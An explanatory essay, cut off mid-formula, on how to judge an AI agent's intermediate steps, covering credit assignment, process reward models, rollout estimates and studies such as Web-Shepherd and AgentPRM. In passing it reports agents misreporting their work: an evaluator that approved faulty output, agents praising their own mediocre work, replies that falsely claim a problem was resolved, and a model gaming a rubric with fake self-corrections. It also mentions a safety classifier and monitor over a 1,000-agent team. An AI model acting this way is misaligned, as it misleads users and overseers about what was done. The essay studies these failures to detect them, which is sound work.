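# Judging an AI agent's intermediate steps when their correctness only shows later

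## What it takes to judge a step before the outcome is known

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor. At each turn, the model writes a message or calls a tool. When it calls a tool, the surrounding software (the harness) carries out the call and returns the result to the model as text. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* counts the harness as part of the agent, because any test of an agent measures the model and the harness together.

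A run, or trajectory, is everything an agent does and observes during one attempt at a task. A step is one action within the run, such as a tool call, an edit or a message, together with the reasoning behind it. The outcome is whether the finished run achieved the task, usually written as 1 or 0. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so each task has its own chance of success, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another.

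A step judge is a person or model that assesses single steps of a run. A step verdict is the label or score the judge gives a step. Some developers train a model only to judge steps and call it a process reward model. During the run, any judge can see only the prefix, the part of the run up to the step in question.

### Why anyone judges unfinished work

Waiting for the outcome before judging an agent's steps can waste a lot of work, because runs are long. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for training language models, Zhang (2026) puts agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns, and mentions one software-repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (fragments of words). Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a much longer project. Claude worked for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way to a proof that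 a computer could check, and a mistake on the first day of such a project can waste the ten days that follow.

Some steps also can't be undone. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours. As safety controls, a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Whether a command is safe to run is a narrower question than whether it helps the proof, but to prevent a bad step, either judgment has to come before the step is taken.

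Reviewers also judge partial work to improve it. In an account of agents that build whole applications, Anthropic describes a planner, a generator that wrote the code one feature at a time, and an evaluator that clicked through the running program after each stage. If the work fell below the threshold on any criterion, the stage failed and the generator received detailed feedback. The developer separated the evaluator from the generator because agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. In early runs, the evaluator still found real faults, reasoned that they did not matter, and approved the work, so the developer rewrote its instructions several times to fix this. When a stronger model came out, the developer dropped the stages and kept a single check at the end. Judging along the way was worthwhile for tasks at the edge of what the agent could do alone, but it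 was unnecessary overhead for easier ones.

### Credit assignment

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the underlying problem in "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" in 1961 and called it credit assignment. A game of chess has a clear result, but "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions", and the problem is how a learner should divide the credit for a win among them. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes this line to define its subject.

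The simplest rule Minsky considered was to divide credit equally, so that if a million decisions went into a win, each would get a millionth of the credit. He thought this could work only where the decisions hardly depend on one another, and that machines whose decisions are that independent are weak at solving problems. His example was a program by R. M. Friedberg that generated short computer programs at random and rewarded the individual instructions in those that worked. It took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky explained that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do something together, and a single instruction has little merit of its own. The same holds for an agent's steps, since an edit is worth little if the diagnosis behind it is wrong.

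Several common training methods still give every part of a run the same credit. As Zhang points out, this means a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

Judging an agent's steps involves dividing credit among successive decisions, though researchers also use the term "credit assignment" for dividing credit among a neural network's parameters or a team's members. Minsky's question is about dividing credit for a known result. A judge in the middle of a run doesn't have a result yet, so it must either forecast one or find some other standard.

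### The chance of success, in symbols

The usual way to make the forecast precise comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. Write *h* for the prefix, *a* for the next step and *R* for the outcome, 1 or 0. The policy, written π, is the agent seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. Three quantities follow:

- *V*(*h*) = P(*R* = 1 | *h*), the chance of success if this agent carries on from the prefix *h*.
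- *Q*(*h*, *a*) = P(*R* = 1 | *h*, *a*), the action value: the chance of success if the agent takes step *a* now and then carries on as it normally would.
- *A*(*h*, *a*) = *Q*(*h*, *a*) − *V*(*h*), the advantage: how much step *a* raises or lowers the chance of success compared with what the agent does on average at that point.

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses these definitions for language-model agents. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) gives the general version, which allows rewards at every step and gives later rewards less weight. With a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end and no discount for later rewards, the expected reward is the probability of success. Pan and Schölkopf's version also uses the history the agent has observed rather than the true state of the world. This suits language-model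 agents well, since an agent working on a large program has seen only the files it has opened.

One property of the advantage is easy to miss. *V* is the average of *Q* over the steps the agent might take, weighted by how likely it is to take them, so the advantages at any point average out to zero:

Σ π(*a* | *h*) · *A*(*h*, *a*) = 0, summing over all possible steps *a*.

The advantage therefore compares a step with what the agent usually does, rather than with the best possible step. The same ordinary step can have a positive advantage for a weak agent and a negative one for a strong agent, so a judgment based on advantage applies only to a particular agent.

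### A run of four steps

Suppose an online shop's monthly sales report leaves out some orders, and an agent has to repair the program that produces it. The fault is a date filter that cuts off the last day of the month, but the complaint given to the agent happens to mention only late-evening orders. The agent starts with a 0.50 chance of success.

The agent first reads the file of tests that the repaired program must pass. It starts this way in half of its attempts and succeeds in 70% of them. In the other half, it goes straight to the code and succeeds in 30%. Reading the file therefore raises *V* from 0.50 to 0.70, an advantage of +0.20.

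Next the agent writes down a wrong diagnosis, though one that fits everything it has seen. It concludes that the program uses the wrong time zone, which pushes late orders into the following month. The agent finds the date filter three times out of four from the same prefix, and then has a 90% chance of success. With the time-zone theory, its chance is only 10%, so *V* falls from 0.70 to 0.10 and the advantage of the diagnosis is −0.60.

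The agent then rewrites the time-zone code. The edit is short and tidy, and does exactly what the diagnosis calls for. The agent always makes this kind of edit after that diagnosis, so *V* stays at 0.10 and the advantage is zero.

Finally, the agent runs the tests. They fail, and the output shows one missing order, picked at random. One in ten of the missing orders is from midday, when a time-zone error could not have moved it into the next month. Seeing one of those would have exposed the mistake in time to fix it. But the output shows an evening order, the agent runs out of time, and *V* goes to 0.

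| Step | *V* before | *V* after | Drop in *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the test file | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Adopts the wrong diagnosis | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Makes a clean edit based on it | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Runs the tests, which fail | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The drops add up to 0.50, which is the starting chance of success minus the outcome. This holds for any values, because the value after one step is the value before the next. Each intermediate value is therefore added once and subtracted once, leaving only the first value and the outcome.

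The last drop needs some care, because the agent did nothing unusual there. It always runs the tests at that point, so the advantage of doing so is zero. The 0.10 went missing because of which order the output displayed. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, separate the two. In a world that always responds to an action in the same way, the advantages alone add up to the outcome minus the starting value. Where the response can vary, a second term has to be added for each step, *B*, the difference between the value after the response and the value expected before it:

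*R* = *V*(start) + sum of all *A* + sum of all *B*.

In the example, this gives 0 = 0.50 + (0.20 − 0.60 + 0 + 0) − 0.10. They call the *A* terms skill and the *B* terms luck. Pan and Schölkopf later proved that the same split holds when the agent has only its history, with "luck" then covering any surprise in what the agent gets back.

A failed run that began with a 0.50 chance of success has a fixed net loss of 0.50 to divide among its steps, so if a judge wrongly blames the test for part of that loss, some other step gets too little blame. A failed run that began at 0.02 has a net loss of only 0.02. The task was nearly hopeless for that agent, and looking for the step that ruined the run would be misguided unless the chance of success had first risen along the way.

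The decisive step is the one where the chance of success falls most, which in this example is the diagnosis. The point of no return is the earliest step after which that chance stays near zero. This is also the diagnosis if 0.10 counts as near zero, but it is the failing test if only lower values count.

The edit left *V* unchanged, and the test was the last chance to rescue the run. If a midday order had come up, the same failing test would have raised *V* from 0.10 to 1. Someone reading only the text of the run would probably praise the edit, which looks like the best work in it, and blame the test, because that is the only place where anything visibly goes wrong. That reader doesn't have the values of *V*. Nobody has them in a real run, and the best one can do is estimate them, for instance by restarting the agent many times from the same prefix and counting successes.

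### Three questions about the same step

It would be too quick to conclude that the reader is simply wrong. "Was that a good step?" can mean at least three things.

**Was it correct given what was known?** The edit was correct if one accepts the diagnosis. The diagnosis is arguable. It fitted all the evidence, but a strict judge might say the agent should have looked at one more missing order before committing to it. In some fields, a step's correctness can be settled immediately. The Fermat proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every line, so there is no doubt whether an intermediate theorem is right, though it may still be useless for the main theorem. Most agent work has no such checker, and Xi and colleagues argue that actions in agent tasks lack clear-cut correctness. Their example is an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website and then uses the back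 button. The click was a poor decision, but it no longer matters once the agent has gone back.

The advantage measures whether a step raised the agent's chance of success. Reading the test file raised it, even though the run failed. Whether a step does this depends on what this agent would go on to do, which someone judging only the step's correctness can ignore.

Judging whether a step contributed to the final outcome requires comparing it with something else the agent might have done. Zhang defines a step's contribution as the expected difference in outcome between that step and a stated alternative, given the same starting situation and the same rules for everything afterwards. The answer depends on the alternative chosen. The time-zone theory lowered the expected outcome by 0.80 compared with the correct diagnosis, and by 0.60 compared with the agent's average behaviour at that point.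 Both figures are equally true, so a judgment of contribution is definite only if the judge names the alternative.

A step can contribute to success without raising the chance of success at all. Pan and Schölkopf imagine two people who each buy a lottery ticket with their favourite numbers, and one of them wins. Choosing those numbers contributed to the win, since other numbers would have lost, but it did not raise the chance of winning, because every choice was equally likely to win. The same is true of an agent that guesses a file name and happens to be right.

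A written record also cannot always show how much a step contributed to the outcome. Suppose an agent sometimes takes route 1 and sometimes route 2, depending on some circumstance missing from the record, and always succeeds. Route 1 might work in every circumstance and route 2 only in those where the agent took it, or the reverse. Zhang shows that the records would be identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the text, the action and the outcome can determine even which route is better. To find out, a judge has to restore the situation and try the other route, or make assumptions that the record cannot confirm. For this reason Zhang objects to combining plausibility, predictive value, information gained and causal contribution in a single number called "credit". The objection is sound, and it applies equally to asking a judge to rate a step from 1 to 10 without saying what the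 rating should measure.

### What makes the judging hard

Even a judge who has settled on one question faces three difficulties.

Useful exploration can look like waste. Xi and colleagues describe an agent that must log in before it can post a comment on a web page. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the page it needs, but the reason is easy to guess. The reason is much harder to guess when an agent opens a twelfth source file and finds nothing, because the record can look the same whether the agent was ruling out the file or wandering about.

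A plausible step can cause an agent to fail its task. The time-zone diagnosis was fluent and consistent with the evidence, and nothing in its wording revealed the error. It was wrong because of a line of code the agent had not read. A judge given the same prefix will not have seen that line either, unless it inspects the code.

The judge may also not know the plan. An agent that deletes a working function may be about to replace it with a better one. The plan is harder to know in a team, because one agent often makes it and another carries it out. In the 1,000-agent project, the lead had instructions to split the problem and hand out the parts, and a reviewer who saw only one helper's work would have had trouble telling a pointless lemma from one that another helper was waiting for. Anthropic's application builder dealt with this by having the generator and the evaluator agree, before any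 code was written, on what would count as done. For one stage, they agreed on 27 criteria. With such an agreement, the evaluator knows what the finished stage should do, but not which steps toward it were good.

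## First view: a step can be judged by whether it was correct when taken

One way to judge a step is by a standard that already applies when the agent takes it. For example, a clerk should confirm that a customer is eligible before sending a refund. A clerk who skips this check is wrong even if the customer turns out to be eligible. On this view, the verdict depends on the step itself and what the agent knew at the time, so a judge can give it without waiting for the outcome.

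The case for this view is strongest when an action is irreversible. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) compares mathematics with booking a flight. A model can write eight solutions to a maths problem and a judge can pick the best one afterwards, but an agent that tries eight times to book a non-refundable ticket may pay for eight tickets. The judge therefore has to assess each action before the agent takes it.

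A good outcome can also hide a bad procedure. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that refunds the right amount without checking eligibility. The customer gets the same message and money as from an agent that did check. An agent rewarded only for the outcome has no reason to keep checking, and sooner or later it will refund someone who isn't eligible.

Step verdicts are also more useful than outcomes for fixing failures. From the outcome of a failed 60-step run, a developer learns only that something went wrong. A verdict that step 14 was incorrect gives the developer a specific step to examine, and the agent can use the judge's written reasons to retry it.

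Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) add a safety argument in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They imagine an assistant that learns to maximise its users' satisfaction over many conversations, which it could do by nudging them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, an action gets no extra reward for changing their preferences later, so training doesn't encourage the nudge.

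### Origins in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first thorough comparison of feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers. They used grade-school word problems with whole-number answers that a program can check. To get step labels, they showed annotators a model's solution beside a reference solution and asked for the first major mistake, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. The final training set had 1,560 solutions and 9,856 labelled steps.

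A model that learned only from whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of the problems wrong. A model that learned to imitate human-written solutions did about as well, at 22.3%. But among the solutions with right answers, 19.8% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's, though the annotators disagreed often enough to make both figures rough. For example, one problem was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. One model worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and correctly answered 12.

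Uesato and colleagues also trained judges to choose among 96 solutions to each problem. With the imitating model, a judge trained on step labels cut the share of right answers with faulty reasoning to 3.5%. A judge trained on final-answer labels did nearly as well, at 4.4%. This second judge's verdicts matched the human step labels 85% of the time but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspected that spotting a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warned that this may not carry over to other fields, because in mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, while elsewhere bad behaviour can produce a result that people rate highly.

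*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels. Labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step also made progress toward the solution. Everything else was negative, including a correct calculation that was too hard to check. A judge built on GPT-4 learned to predict these labels and scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct.

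The judge then chose one of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and its choice was right 78.2% of the time. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it was right 72.9% of the time. On the same questions, a judge trained on final answers was right 63.8% of the time, and taking the most common answer was right 61.3% of the time.

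The two judges had learned from different sets of solutions, which could also have affected the result. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large judge supplied the labels instead of humans, and every new judge learned from the same solutions. Judges trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. The researchers argued that step labels make credit assignment easier because they mark where a solution failed. They attributed the earlier near-tie at DeepMind to its small number of step labels.

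The annotators in both projects knew the right answer, and those at DeepMind also had a full solution. They had help in labeling whether a step was correct that the judge of an unfinished agent run usually lacks.

### What changed with agents

An agent's steps depend on what its tools return as well as on its reasoning. *PRO-Step* (2026) makes this point about models that search for documents while answering a question. The judge has to check both that each step follows logically and that the retrieved passages support it, because a valid deduction can rest on a claim that isn't in any passage.

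More than one action can also be right at a given step. An agent can often reach the same web page through a menu or a search box, and a judge that has learned one route may mark down the other.

Multiplying step scores also makes less sense for agents, because an agent can often notice a mistake and recover, while a single mistake usually ruins a proof. A solution of ten steps, each with a 0.98 probability of being correct, scores 0.82, but a run of 64 such steps scores only 0.27.

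For reasons like these, developers have had to decide what a step label means. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels for a step's correctness from labels for its value, which is the chance of eventual success after taking it. Some recent judges give a separate score for each.

### Building a step judge

Judging whether a step is correct requires a written definition of a correct step. *VersaPRM* (2025), which concerns reasoning rather than agents, uses a rubric to grade steps as good, OK or bad. A good step is accurate, easy to verify, consistent with what came before and sensible in its direction. A step can still be good if that direction turns out to be wrong, as long as the approach was logical.

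In the sales-report example, the agent blamed the time zone for a fault in a date filter. Under this rubric, "check the time-zone code, since the missing orders are late ones" would be a good step, even though the check finds nothing. "The time-zone code is the cause" would be a bad step because it is false, but a judge would have to read the program to know that. An agent does better under such a rubric if it presents its guesses as guesses, which seems right.

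If an organisation has a fixed procedure, that can serve as the rubric. For open-ended tasks, the usual substitute is a checklist of subgoals. According to Liu and colleagues, people write some of these criteria, models derive others from the task instruction, and some judges write their own. If the criteria leave out an important requirement, the score can mislead even when the judge's explanation sounds convincing.

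The developer then either gives the criteria to an existing model in a prompt or trains a model on labelled steps. Some judges output only a number, while others write a critique before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues find that judges that write critiques are generally more accurate than number-only judges of the same size, but slower and more expensive.

### A worked case: Web-Shepherd

Kim and colleagues built Web-Shepherd, a judge for agents that use websites, from human demonstrations. Trained annotators wrote tasks and carried them out in a browser, and ten reviewers removed vague instructions and runs they couldn't reproduce. Easy tasks typically took about 5 steps and hard ones about 20.

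GPT-4o then turned each demonstration into a checklist, usually of three to five subgoals. The subgoals were deliberately coarse so that the judge would not require a particular order. For example, applying one filter and then another became "filtering".

The judge also needed examples of worse actions. At each point in a demonstration, Kim and colleagues sampled five actions from various agents and kept the ones that differed from the human's. Some of these would have worked just as well, such as clicking a search box instead of typing into it. Simple rules removed the obvious cases, but any that remained would have trained the judge to reject a good action.

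When Web-Shepherd judges a new task, it writes a checklist from the user's instruction. For each proposed action, it looks at the current page, writes feedback and marks every checklist item "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". The score uses the probabilities that the model gives to those words:

score = (1/*L*) · Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 · P(In Progress)], summing over the *L* items.

If one of four items is certainly done, another is certainly in progress and the other two haven't started, the score is (1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.375. This score measures progress as well as correctness, but it still fits the first view because the checklist comes from the task and the score doesn't include an estimate of how this particular agent will continue.

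In a test on the WebArena set of web tasks, judges had to choose between a human's action and four rejected ones at each step. The larger version of Web-Shepherd, with 8 billion parameters, ranked the human's action first at every step in 85% of runs. GPT-4o did so in 15%, with or without a checklist. The WebArena percentages are all multiples of five, so the set probably has only about 20 runs. On a larger set drawn from other websites, Web-Shepherd's figure was between 51% and 61%.

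Picking the human's action is useful only if it helps an agent finish tasks. Kim and colleagues tested this on 165 tasks by having an agent propose five actions at each step and carry out the one with the highest score. The success rates were:

| Agent | No judge | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Web-Shepherd (8B) as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.6% | 24.2% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

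These models are old now, but the comparison still shows how a judge's quality affects an agent. The weaker agent with a good judge did better than the stronger agent alone. The stronger agent did worse with a poor judge than with none, and the GPT-4o-mini judge without a checklist lowered the GPT-4o-mini agent's success rate to 15.8%. Written feedback also helped, but less. When the agent used it to revise an action that had scored lower than the previous one, its success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.9%.

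Web-Shepherd's most common errors included giving a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information. It also misread pages when it failed to account for the effects of earlier actions, and it wrote checklists that called for a filter on sites that had none, a requirement the agent would be unable to meet.

### Runs with known errors

Kim and colleagues had to treat the human's action as the right one. Mohammadi avoided this by building a simulated customer-support desk, with seven tools, where the correct procedure is known exactly. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm eligibility. It must then either refund exactly the authorised amount or pass the case to a human, and reply without claiming anything it hasn't seen. The refund tool doesn't enforce this procedure and will pay out even if the agent hasn't checked eligibility,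 as many real payment systems would.

A script first produces a correct run. A program then changes one step, such as deleting the eligibility check, and replays the run so that the tools respond as they really would to the change. Each faulty run therefore has a matching correct run. The test used 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. In 175 of the faulty runs, the agent still made the right refund or correctly passed the case on, so even a perfect check of that outcome would have missed the faults.

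Mohammadi showed one judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Another judge, using the same 14-billion-parameter model, saw every step and had instructions to check each one against the procedure. Each judge's score was the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of matching clean runs it flagged. A judge that flags runs at random, or flags every run, scores about zero.

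Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. The reply-only judge scored zero on these because it read the same text in the faulty runs and their clean twins, and flagged both equally often. In an ordinary test, its flag rates of 34% to 76%, depending on the kind of fault, would look like partial success. The judge often flagged refunds in general, including 13 of 17 full-price refunds in clean runs, and two kinds of fault occurred only in runs that ended in a refund. Overall, it flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs.

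The step judge flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, nearly half of its alarms would be false. The instructions mattered as well as what the model was shown. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked only whether the reply was right, its score on these faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

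The step judge was much worse at checking the reply itself. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but then added a false sentence to its message, such as a claim that it had cancelled a subscription. The step judge caught nine of these: all eight that used the same sentence about a voucher, and only one of the other 42. Model size may matter too, since an 8-billion-parameter step judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all the clean ones.

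A program with eight rules caught 200 of the 300 faults with no false alarms. It caught every skipped eligibility check and every wrong refund amount, so a developer doesn't need a model to judge steps covered by rules this definite. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues for such checks because agents can learn to game a trained judge.

Artificial faults may be easier to catch than real ones. Mohammadi also let the 14-billion-parameter model run the support desk itself 60 times. The rule program found problems in 13 runs, and the step judge flagged only six of them. In the seven it passed, the agent had looked up the order, taken no further action, and written a reply that sounded as if the problem had been resolved. This is the most worrying result in the study, even though the same model was acting as agent and judge, which may have made it more lenient.

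### Rubric scores and right answers

If correct steps matter, runs with better steps should succeed more often. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, tested this on mathematics problems. They gave each problem its own rubric, listing steps a good solution should contain and mistakes it should avoid. A model then judged which items each solution met and at which step. Two of the researchers judged the same 664 items and agreed with the model on 89% of them. They agreed with it 81% of the time on which step an item belonged to.

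Among 100 solutions, those with right answers contained 74.2% of the recommended steps and 2.5% of the listed mistakes. Those with wrong answers contained 24.7% of the recommended steps and 24.2% of the mistakes. The correlation between a right answer and the share of recommended steps was 0.62.

This link is strong partly because of how Xie and colleagues made the rubrics. GPT-5 wrote them after comparing successful and failed solutions, with access to the correct answer. In one published example, a recommended step is to state that the required value equals 10, which is the answer, so a solution that reaches it will naturally score well. Xie and colleagues also tested only mathematics and some programming, not agents that use tools.

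Even in mathematics, solutions with right answers often contain wrong steps, and solutions with wrong answers often contain right ones. Xie and colleagues had a model judge each step in 1,000 solutions. The model judged 18.2% of the steps to be wrong in solutions with right answers, and 49.9% to be right in solutions with wrong answers. Training on the final answer alone rewards those wrong steps and penalises those right ones.

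When Xie and colleagues rewarded a model with a single overall rubric score for each solution, it learned to write phrases that looked like careful self-correction, about 25 per solution compared with one before training. Rewarding each step separately cut this to about 15, and average accuracy on six sets of problems rose from 69.0% to 72.5%.

### Actions with no clear right or wrong

The main objection to this view is that many agent actions are not clearly correct or incorrect, as Xi and colleagues illustrated with the wrong click and the back button. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* cites their work and adds that correctness therefore "must be estimated from eventual outcomes". If that were true of every action, judging correctness would just be an indirect way of predicting success.

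Some actions can be judged when they are taken. An agent that skips a required eligibility check has broken a rule, whether or not the customer was eligible. An agent that tells a customer about a cancellation that never happened has invented something, even if the customer is satisfied. Mohammadi's instructions to the step judge include this principle: "a right answer reached the wrong way is still a failure". I would make no exception for lucky runs, because the rule is meant to guard against luck.

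But rules cover only some of what agents do, and extending them can flag harmless steps. Mohammadi's program originally had no rule about the exact sequence of steps, so it missed runs in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the refund policy. A rule requiring the script's exact sequence caught all 50 of these. The same rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original program had passed when a model did the work itself. In some of those, the agent had skipped the eligibility check before passing the case on, which is a real breach, but in others it had only passed a case on twice. The step judge had the same difficulty, and its four alarms on runs that the program had passed were all about a repeated call. Repeating a call may waste a little time, but like the wrong click, it need not affect anything that follows.

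Rules also don't help a judge choose between two permitted actions. No rule specifies which source file a programming agent should open next, or how many missing orders it should examine before making a diagnosis. In the sales-report run, the agent broke no rule and made up no evidence, so a judge looking only for those faults would pass all four steps, including the diagnosis that cut the agent's chance of success from 0.70 to 0.10.

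## Second view: a step is as good as the chance of success it leaves

The time-zone diagnosis broke no rule, but it did more damage than any other step in the sales-report run. A judge can catch such a step by estimating how likely the agent is to finish the task from there. On this view, a good step leaves the agent with a high chance of success, or a higher one than before, and correctness matters only as far as it affects that chance.

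Every action leaves some chance of success, so this view applies even to actions that no rule covers. For instance, an agent may succeed more often after opening one source file than another. A wrong click that the agent undoes with the back button barely lowers its chance of success, so it counts as only a minor error.

The view is also good for exposing traps. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. Pushing a certain box to the right is a legal move and looks like progress, but it leaves the box against a wall. To push it down from there, the agent would have to stand in the cell above it, which is blocked. Someone reading the moves might praise the push, but an agent that tries to finish the puzzle from that position fails every time.

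### Finishing the task many times from the same point

The simplest way to estimate *V* is to restore the situation just after a step, let the agent finish the task *K* times from there, and count the successes. Each fresh completion is a continuation, or rollout. The share of successes is the estimate, and its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is

√(*V*(1 − *V*) / *K*).

With *V* = 0.5 and eight continuations, the estimate's standard error is 0.18, and 29% of the time the estimate will be either 0.25 or lower or 0.75 or higher. Large drops are still easy to see. The fall from 0.70 to 0.10 at the time-zone diagnosis is about three times the standard error of the difference between two such estimates. Small changes are much harder to detect. Telling a chance of 0.50 from one of 0.60 with reasonable confidence takes about 200 continuations from each point.

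Many developers have used a cruder rule, the hard label, which is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes both this and the soft label, which is the share of continuations that succeed. If each of *K* continuations succeeds with probability *V*, the chance of a hard label of 1 is 1 − (1 − *V*)^*K*. With *V* = 0.1 and *K* = 8, that is 57%, so a step is labeled good more often than not even though the agent fails nine times out of ten after taking it. Extra continuations make this worse, and with 16 the chance rises to 81%.

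Applied to the sales-report run with eight continuations per step, the rule gives these results:

| Step | *V* after | Standard error of the soft label | Chance of a "good" hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the test file | 0.70 | 0.16 | over 99.9% |
| Adopts the wrong diagnosis | 0.10 | 0.11 | 57% |
| Makes a clean edit based on it | 0.10 | 0.11 | 57% |
| Runs the tests, which fail | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

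A judge that blames the first step labeled "bad" would pick the diagnosis 43% of the time, the edit 25% and the failing tests 32%.

### From any success to changes in the chance

The hard rule comes from work on math problems. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to label steps without paying human annotators, so they defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. A 7-billion-parameter model finished each partial solution eight times, producing labels for about 440,000 solutions. They trained their judge on hard labels because these were more convenient.

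A 67-billion-parameter model then wrote 256 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and the judge chose one solution for each problem. Its choice was right 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for a judge trained on final answers and 45.4% for the most common answer. The gain was small, but it required no human step labels.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduced the computation this method needs by using a binary search to find the first error. If any continuation from the middle of a solution succeeds, the search moves to the second half. If none does, it moves to the first half. In a 64-step solution, this takes about 48 continuations instead of 512. The shortcut relies on errors being permanent. If an agent gets into trouble at step 20 and recovers by step 30, a search that starts at step 32 would miss the trouble.

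*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out another weakness of the hard rule. The rule treats a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a score that includes the change. It adds to *Q* a multiple of the change in the chance of success for an agent that gets *n* attempts and keeps the best one. That chance is 1 − (1 − *Q*)^*n*. With four attempts, a rise from 10% to 50% becomes a rise from 34% to 94%, while a fall from 60% to 55% becomes a fall from 97% to 96%. A setback that a few more tries would repair therefore brings only a small penalty.

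Xiong and colleagues compared three ways of turning continuations into labels: the hard rule, a version of Setlur's score, and a simpler rule that divides the chance of success after the step by the chance before it. In one of their experiments, a step was good if this ratio exceeded 0.8. By that standard, the time-zone diagnosis is bad because it cuts the chance to a seventh, while the edit that follows is good because it leaves the chance unchanged.

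They tested the resulting judges on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which humans have marked the first wrong step. A 7-billion-parameter judge that reasoned in writing before each verdict scored 53.8 out of 100 when trained on labels from the hard rule, 61.9 with Setlur's score and 60.5 with the ratio. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored between 34.8 and 36.2 with all three, so better labels helped only the larger, more capable judge.

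### Restoring the situation

A developer can have a model continue a mathematical solution just by giving it the text so far. An agent's situation also includes files, databases, open web pages and sometimes other people. A developer can copy a folder of code and restart from the copy, but can't take back an email that a customer has read or return a live website to yesterday's prices. Estimation by continuations therefore works mainly in simulators and isolated copies of software, where developers can use it to study runs or train a judge for later use.

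It also takes a lot of computation. The software-repair runs mentioned earlier averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Eight continuations after every turn would make 512 per run, or more than 30 million tokens if each continuation covers half a run on average. Even for short mathematical solutions, Xiong and colleagues needed about 14 days on eight high-end graphics processors to label the steps for 40,000 problems, with 16 continuations per step.

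Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, avoided having to restore the situation by running an agent many times on the same tasks from the start, grouping the runs that had passed through the same history and action, and averaging their outcomes. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text game where the agent does household chores using commands such as "go to shelf 1". After three rounds of training on these estimates, a 3-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. The grouping works because the game offers few commands, so the same histories recur. But a programming agent that writes free text will almost never produce the same history twice.

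### AgentPRM: promise and progress

Xi and colleagues, whose AgentPRM supplied the back-button example, trained a judge from ordinary complete runs, without running continuations from the middle of a run. The judge is a language model that reads a prefix and an action and outputs a number. They want this number to capture both promise, the chance of success after the action (*Q*), and progress, the change the action makes to that chance (*A*).

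They argue for scoring progress as well because they worry that a judge scoring only promise would discourage an agent from opening the login page when it must log in before posting a comment. A perfect estimate of *Q* would not have this problem, because opening a page the agent needs does not lower its chance of success and may raise it. The case for adding progress therefore depends on estimates of *Q* being imperfect.

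The training method shows how progress helps. Write *M*ₜ for the judge's number at step *t*, and *Q̂*ₜ for the label it should learn to predict. Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

- Promise: the average of ½(*M*ₜ − *Q̂*ₜ)².
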